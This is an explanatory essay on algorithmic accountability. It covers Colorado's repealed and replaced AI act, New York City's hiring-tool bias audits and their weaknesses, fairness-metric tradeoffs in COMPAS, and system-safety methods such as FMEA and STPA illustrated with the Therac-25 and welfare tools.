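Colorado's 2024 AI act combined disclosure with risk management. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It called these systems "high-risk", a term the EU also uses but defines differently. Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race or sex. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written analyses of how a system might harm people and what the company is doing about it. A deployer could demonstrate reasonable care by following NIST's risk framework, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026),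 an analysis by the law firm Goodwin.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but objected that it created a "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). He soon set up a working group to revise it. Industry critics called the duties unworkable and said they would stifle innovation and burden small companies most (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). The state delayed the start date from February to June 2026.

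The federal government also opposed Colorado's act. President Trump argued that state laws against algorithmic discrimination impose race- and sex-conscious mandates on developers, and he singled out the act in an executive order in December 2025. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued the state, claiming that the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had sought to intervene against a state AI law.

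On 14 May 2026, Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repealed and replaced the old act. The old act had not yet taken effect. Both houses had passed the new bill by overwhelming majorities.

| Subject | 2024 act (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated tools whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
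| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty of care; existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme | No duty |
| Impact assessment | Deployers must complete one every year | No duty |
| Developers' documents | Uses, testing, data governance and risks, for deployers; a public statement online | Uses, categories of training data, limitations and instructions, for deployers only |
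| Reports to the state | Companies must report discrimination they discover | No duty to report; companies must keep records for three years |
| Notice of the tool's use | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |

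Little in the right-hand column is new. The 2024 act already allowed for human review on appeal, though Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it as an addition. Legislators kept the old act's disclosure provisions, with some changes, and removed its risk-management provisions.

They did tighten the rule on human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. Lawyers disagree about whether the new law is broader or narrower overall. Goodwin points to the lower threshold for covered tools and the end of exemptions for banks, while Davis Wright Tremaine emphasises the exclusion of routine technologies and low-stakes uses.

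### What an applicant gains and loses

Suppose the screening tool ranks a Colorado applicant 300th and the employer rejects her. From January, the employer will have to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days. She can find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct a wrong date on her record but has no right to correct the score itself. She can also ask for a human review to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable", which may be limited when an employer receives 50,000 applications.

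These rights fix two of the weak steps in the argument for disclosure, because the applicant learns that the tool exists and can do something about her own rejection. They don't help her see a pattern across applicants. If the tool marks down women, each woman it rejects sees only her own rejection and a plausible explanation for it. The old act would have required the employer to analyse the risk of such discrimination every year, though the employer might have done this badly. The new law doesn't require the analysis.

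In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC similarly criticizes legislators for removing important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also objects that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. The objection about lawsuits is fair, but it applies equally to the 2024 act.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 they usually get 60 days to fix the violation first, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. The General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

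### The draft rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when he held a public hearing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind it. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

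xAI's lawsuit may delay enforcement further. In April the court accepted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement of the old act and of any replacement passed that session. The suspension covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continues. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suit was still going on in October and that enforcement remained suspended. The repeal removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, so the court may find that some or all of its claims no longer matter.

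### Why disclosure survived

The repeal is weak evidence about whether risk management works, because nobody ever had to comply with the old act. It is better evidence about which duties are easier to defend politically. To require reasonable care, legislators had to name a harm that companies must prevent. They named discrimination, and the federal government attacked them for it. Legislators can require an explanation without taking a position on which outcomes are fair. Disclosure is also probably cheaper for companies, though good figures are scarce. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs even for the lighter law.

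Colorado's 2024 act added risk management duties to disclosure duties, and legislators removed the risk management duties when opposition grew. This fits poorly with the idea that governance is moving from disclosure to risk management, but it does not show a simple reversal either. Other lawmakers still combine the two. The EU's AI Act requires both, and California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage the most serious risks.

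Lawsuits may bring risk management back to Colorado. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it cancels contract terms that would shift one company's share to the other. Goodwin argues that this could lead both companies to adopt the testing and internal controls that legislators had just removed from the law, to prove they took care. The argument is plausible for a software company with many large customers. But it depends on rejected applicants suing under existing discrimination law, and each will receive an explanation of only her own case.

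## What does a bias audit measure, and what did New York's law show?

A bias audit measures how each group of applicants fared, which can reveal patterns that an explanation of any one applicant's result would not. New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial hiring software, and much of the evidence on how they work comes from there.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

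A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage of hiring. An auditor calculates the group's impact ratio by dividing this rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.50 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is 0.84.

American regulators have compared selection rates in this way since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The women's ratio in the example is just above 0.8.

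The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", so an employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be acting lawfully. American law lets people challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to, but the employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. For example, a fire service may require recruits to carry heavy equipment up a ladder even though fewer women pass. Applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

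An employer with a ratio above 0.8 may also be breaking the law. Suppose 25,000 men and 25,000 women apply to a large company, and 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women advance. The ratio is 0.9, but 1,250 fewer women than men advance, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. When there are few applicants, a ratio below 0.8 may be due to chance. If 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.7, but the gap could easily be luck. For this reason, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant. The gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty if the groups had equal prospects. The gap between 30 and 21 is about 1.5 standard errors, so it would not count.

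Missing information can affect the ratio even more than chance does. Suppose another 40 people apply without recording their sex, and 10 of them advance. If those 10 are men and the other 30 are women, then 60 of 110 men and 42 of 130 women have advanced, and the women's ratio falls from 0.84 to about 0.59. If instead the 10 are women and the 30 are men, women have the higher selection rate and the men's ratio is about 0.81. If the 40 are half men and half women, and both halves advance at the same rate, the women's ratio is about 0.85, almost the same as before. The first two cases are unlikely extremes, but the auditor can't tell from the records which case is closest to the truth.

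### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The impact ratio does not measure whether the people who advance are suited to the job. Other fairness measures depend on whether predictions were correct, and a dispute about software for courts showed that these measures can conflict with one another.

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether police arrested each person again within two years. Among those who were not rearrested, about 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants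 and 59 per cent of the white defendants with such a score were rearrested.

Both sets of figures were correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this could be, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For COMPAS, p is the base rate, the share of a group whom police rearrest. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who are rearrested. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the program did not label high-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the program labelled high-risk. ProPublica's main complaint was about the FPR, and Northpointe's defence was about the PPV.

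Counting people shows where the identity comes from. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, 500 people will be rearrested, and the program labels 60 per cent of them, or 300, high-risk. These 300 are 60 per cent of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who will not be rearrested, so the FPR is 200/500, or 0.40.

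Now take a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR. The program correctly labels 180 of the 300 people who will be rearrested. It labels 300 people in all, so the other 120 labels go to people who will not be rearrested. There are 700 such people in the group, which makes the FPR 120/700, or about 0.17. A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and the program misses the same share of future arrests in both. Yet someone who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

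However well it is programmed, a useful program that makes any errors cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both groups if their base rates differ. Its designers can equalise the FPR by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then at least one of the other two measures must differ. They have to judge which kind of error is the least unfair, because mathematics alone doesn't determine the answer. The base rates are also open to dispute, because if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the police.

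The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants from one group would do a job well but only 30 per cent from another, perhaps because fewer of them had the chance to train for it. A screening tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both groups would advance 500 of every 1,000 applicants from the first group and 300 from the second. The impact ratio would be 0.6, well below four-fifths, even though the tool finds suitable people equally well in both groups. The employer could raise the ratio with a lower cut-off for the second group, but federal law has banned different cut-offs by race or sex since 1991.

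An auditor can rarely calculate a hiring tool's false negative rate or false positive rate, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The impact ratio requires only each applicant's group and result, which is a large part of its appeal.

### What Local Law 144 requires and omits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. In its final rule, DCWP (2023) based the audit calculations on the federal guidelines but did not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other minimum. The table lists the main duties described in the law, the rule and DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

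| Subject | What employers must do | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Have an auditor compare sexes, races, and combinations of the two | Age, disability and other protected traits; auditors may skip any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data |
| Data | Use records of real applicants, or test data if there are too few | Standards for test data; any duty to separate one kind of job from another |
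| Results | Publish a summary with rates, impact ratios and the number of people in unknown categories | A minimum ratio; any duty to act on a bad result; a central register |
| Notice | Tell applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool | A general right to have a person assess the application instead |
| Enforcement | Pay civil penalties for violations | A right for applicants to sue under this law |

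This law would therefore let an employer publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The New York City Council set penalties that are small for a large company, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted as a separate violation.

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. Under DCWP's rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose a recruiter reads the first fifty CVs on a ranked list. The employer might argue that the score only orders the list and that she uses her own judgement to choose among the fifty. But an applicant ranked 300th would be rejected on the score alone.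 Two employers could use the same tool in nearly the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

The calculation for tools that give scores has a further weakness. The auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, and 40 are from men and 10 from women, women are a quarter as likely as men to have their CVs read. The required audit would miss this because it compares the groups at the median rather than at the cut-off the employer uses.

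### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 student investigators to check 391 employers as a job seeker would. About five months after the law came into force, the students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Others may be waiting for an auditor, may have sent their notices by email, or may have posted their reports on pages that the students never found. Some may have seen the results and chosen to keep them private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it.

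If a quarter of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 98 should have posted an audit and most of those were breaking the law, but if only a twentieth used one, compliance was nearly complete. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, but they don't record how much weight each employer gives to its output, which determines whether the law applies.

Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports that Wright's team found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. This might mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, but it might equally mean that employers with worse results decided not to post them, especially since a low ratio could attract a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced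 discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, had a report among them. DCWP kept no public list of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. For the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024, although the law requires an audit every year that a tool is in use.

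In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96 per cent in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have a roughly even chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of men and women alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no such clear pattern, and some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups.

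Missing data make even these figures uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed, for each group, that everyone with missing information belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. On this assumption, which they accept is unlikely, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still high for audits that readers might take as showing no bias. Auditors can't narrow this range themselves because DCWP does not let them estimate the missing race or sex.

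The researchers also found more basic faults. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and some auditors had given imaginary applicants scores from a random-number generator. Random scores produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is, so such an audit cannot detect bias. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. In 62 per cent, the researchers could not tell which job the tool had been used for. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

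### Pooling different jobs

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they use it for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Sarah Bana, a researcher who worked with Bommasani, told a trade journalist how combining records can hide bias (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). A tool might favour a group for warehouse jobs and mark it down for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced.

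Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 men and 100 women apply for finance jobs. In the warehouse, 50 men and 30 women advance, while in finance, 30 men and 50 women do. The impact ratio is 0.6 for both jobs, against women in the warehouse and against men in finance. When the two jobs are combined, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1.

Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in real data. They obtained about 4 million applications made from 2018 to 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games designed by the vendor pymetrics to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff and either recommended them or did not. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3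 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90.

When the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 15 per cent. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. The adverse impact occurred even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

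The data come from before the city began to enforce Local Law 144, so the study doesn't test the law. About 60 per cent of applicants had not recorded their race, and the game-based tools it examined may behave differently from tools that read CVs. The researchers could not judge whether any employer had acted illegally, because they did not know whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well for the employer. None of these limitations affects the comparison of pooled and separate results, which shows that an auditor who follows the city's guidance on pooling can miss disparities that they would find by examining each job separately.

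### How the city enforced the law

DCWP waited for complaints and received very few. An applicant would have to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that nobody had audited it to complain about a missing audit. The department's head told the City Council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

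The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

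The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and DCWP had picked the companies from those lists. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply and provided no information about the much larger number that had published nothing.

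DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but null compliance and a helpline that lost most of the test complaints would leave little evidence either way. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's.

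### Changes in 2026

The audit requirement seems to have stayed the same in 2026. In August, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still presented the original rule and the 2023 questions and answers. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the duties of private employers.

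Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A larger staff could fix the helpline and check published audits more carefully, but it would still need a way to find employers that wrongly decide they are exempt.

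Other states have borrowed from New York's law without copying its audit requirement. From October 2027, a 2026 Connecticut law will require employers to notify people about automated tools, but not to test the tools for bias. Courts there may consider such testing as evidence in a discrimination case (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment and requires notice, but it does not require an audit either.

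### The case for bias audits

There is a good case for bias audits despite New York's experience. They cost less than most other ways of examining a tool, because the auditor needs only a list of applicants with their groups and results, not access to the code. The arithmetic is simple division, so it is easy to check. The results are also comparable in principle, because an impact ratio of 0.7 means the same thing for every tool if auditors calculate it the same way. A model card, by contrast, may describe fairness in whatever terms suit the developer. Gerchick and colleagues could find the faults in 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish numbers.

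An audit can also help people bring legal claims, because it gives figures for whole groups. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. A published audit could help someone in his position start a case, although New York's audits would help only with the claim about race. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintended discrimination, which made such claims harder to pursue through the government. Individuals can still sue, and published figures are probably more valuable to them than before.

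### Faults of this law and limits of any such test

Legislators could correct most of what went wrong in New York. A central register would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from quietly replacing old audits. To reduce null compliance, a law could require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated tools in hiring and to explain any exemption it claims. Auditors could report a range of possible ratios when data are missing, and compare groups at the cut-off the employer uses. The law could also cover age and disability, and ban invented scores.

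Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. This would avoid pooling, but ratios for a job with 25 applicants mean very little, and the researchers themselves left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. A sensible rule might require separate results for large positions and let auditors group similar small ones.

Better drafting would not solve some other problems. A tool that ignored the CVs and picked names at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, so a good ratio is no evidence that a tool can recognise a good candidate. Nor does a bad ratio show the cause, which may be a fault in the model or its training data, or that fewer people in one group have had the chance to gain the relevant experience. An auditor could learn more from Cen and Alur's test with paired CVs, but would need access to the tool.

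The ratio also doesn't show whether hiring would be more or less equal without the tool. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters. If a tool has a ratio of 0.75 and the recruiters it replaced had a ratio of 0.6, abandoning the tool because of its audit and returning to those recruiters would make hiring less equal.

Auditors who examine one tool at one employer will miss harm that builds up across employers. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimated that people would need to apply for 25 positions to be 99.9 per cent sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Each employer's impact ratios could be perfect even if the models rejected the same people everywhere,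 because those people need not share a race or a sex.

A tool's impact ratio also doesn't measure what people do with the tool's output. If the tool puts equal shares of men and women in the top fifty and the recruiter then interviews mostly men, its impact ratio is still 1.

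## What does system-level risk management see that a model audit misses?

When a recruiter picks mostly men from a balanced shortlist, the harm comes from how the recruiter, the tool and the employer's procedures work together. System safety engineers have studied such combinations for decades, mostly in aircraft, power stations and medical machines. Their central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, so testing the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

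*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the argument that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It treats benchmark scores and measures of bias as facts about one component, the model. Developers need these facts, but a good score does not show that a hospital or a city can use the model safely. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system if something else catches its errors. Nancy Leveson, the American engineer who shaped much of modern system safety, concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

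### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times the usual current at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. The main danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, so nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

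An older model, the Therac-20, had electrical circuits and mechanical locks that prevented this regardless of what the computer did. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most of her patients had X-rays. She was experienced and typed fast. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the other entries. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator corrected the entry within that time, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen displayed "beam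 ready", and she started the treatment.

The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The beam had overwhelmed the sensors, so the display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. Operators were used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was trying to get off the table when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the accident.

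AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose and died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, which required typing quickly.

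The Therac-25 accidents did involve a faulty component, because the program contained an error. But the Therac-20 contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago found it after noticing that fuses blew whenever new students practised on that machine. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam off. Someone who reviewed only the code could have found the error in both machines without learning that it would blow fuses on the Therac-20 and kill patients on the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner therefore treat safety as a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. They add that coding errors are unusual in computer-related accidents, which more often involve omissions in the software's requirements.

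### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The developers of one widely used tool designed it to predict each patient's future health-care costs. This seemed sensible, since sicker people generally cost more to treat.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The tool predicted costs well, so it understated how much care Black patients needed. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

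Ordinary checks would probably have missed this. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably. An impact ratio would have been misleading. Only about 12 per cent of the patients in the study were Black, so the tool was already choosing Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. An auditor who compared selection rates might have concluded that it favoured Black patients.

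The researchers found the problem because they had data on illness as well as cost. A model audit can therefore catch such a fault if the auditor asks what the hospital wants the score for and has the data to check. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers had worried about bias but still did not realise that their choice of target concealed it. The remedy was a change to the model. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that also predicted illness, which cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

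### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest methods safety engineers have for finding dangers before an accident. It dates from American military projects of the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system, the ways each part could fail, and the effects of each failure. In a common version, the team scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

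The part of the CV-screening tool that extracts text from the applicant's file might scramble a two-column CV, so that a qualified person gets a low score. A team might rate this failure 7 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, then multiply these to get a risk score of 336. A server outage does little harm and everyone notices it immediately, so its risk score might be 3 × 4 × 1, or 12.

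*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to connect a company's ethics principles to its engineering work. A breach of a principle counts as a failure, as a cracked part would for an aircraft engineer. The framework is for internal auditors, who can see training data and design documents that companies keep from outsiders and can act before a product launches.

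The audit has five stages. During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it might harm. They then map the people and systems involved and begin the FMEA. Next they collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, and write any that are missing or make the product team do so. They test the product, starting with the most serious risks in the FMEA. Finally, they compare the results with the principles and agree on changes with the engineers, or recommend that the company abandon the product.

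Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The company's principles include fairness, and the FMEA shows that the booth could breach this principle because its smile detector may not respond to autistic people or to people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The auditors test the detector on such cases and also find that about 78 per cent of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The engineers can then retrain the model on more varied faces, or keep the detector off unless a customer turns it on. A file records each step, as American law requires for medical devices, so that someone can later trace a design decision back to the principle behind it.

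This partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint that AI developers lacked methods for applying principles. However, Raji and colleagues tried their framework on only two invented cases, the one already described and a tool that predicts child abuse. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. They also do not say how close a model's performance must be across groups, though they suggest that companies could set thresholds as safety engineers do.

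A more basic weakness of FMEA is that it starts from things that fail. The health-care tool predicted costs well, so a team checking its components for malfunctions could easily have missed the problem. Under Raji and colleagues' wider definition of failure, the team could have listed "predicts cost correctly but understates need", but only if someone had already thought of it.

### Accidents as failures of control

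In 2004 Leveson proposed a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Under this model, investigators look for inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. The operator in Tyler believed that her patient had received too little radiation. Her display showed the same thing, and pressing "proceed" was reasonable given that belief.

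Roel Dobbe, a researcher in Delft, brought these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe explains that a controller needs a goal that includes safety, the power to act, the ability to observe what is happening and an accurate process model. Dobbe argues that the Dutch government failed on all four counts in the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The government's process model left out, among other things, what a false accusation would do to a family. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes.

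System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, is a way of looking for such gaps before an accident. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developer wrote from the text of the law and that legal experts have checked. It does not learn from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

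### STPA for a welfare tool

STPA starts with losses, meaning harms to whatever the people concerned value. De Troya and colleagues identified three for Avola: the city denies benefits to someone who is eligible, the tool gets worse without anyone correcting it, or a person has no effective way to contest a wrong decision.

The team then lists hazards, which lead to a loss only when conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard is that caseworkers cannot tell how Avola reached a recommendation. This is harmless when the recommendation is right, but it makes a wrong one hard to spot. Engineers define hazards this way to concentrate on what they can change. For example, the city can keep an old address from determining the outcome of a claim, even though it can't make everyone report a new address promptly.

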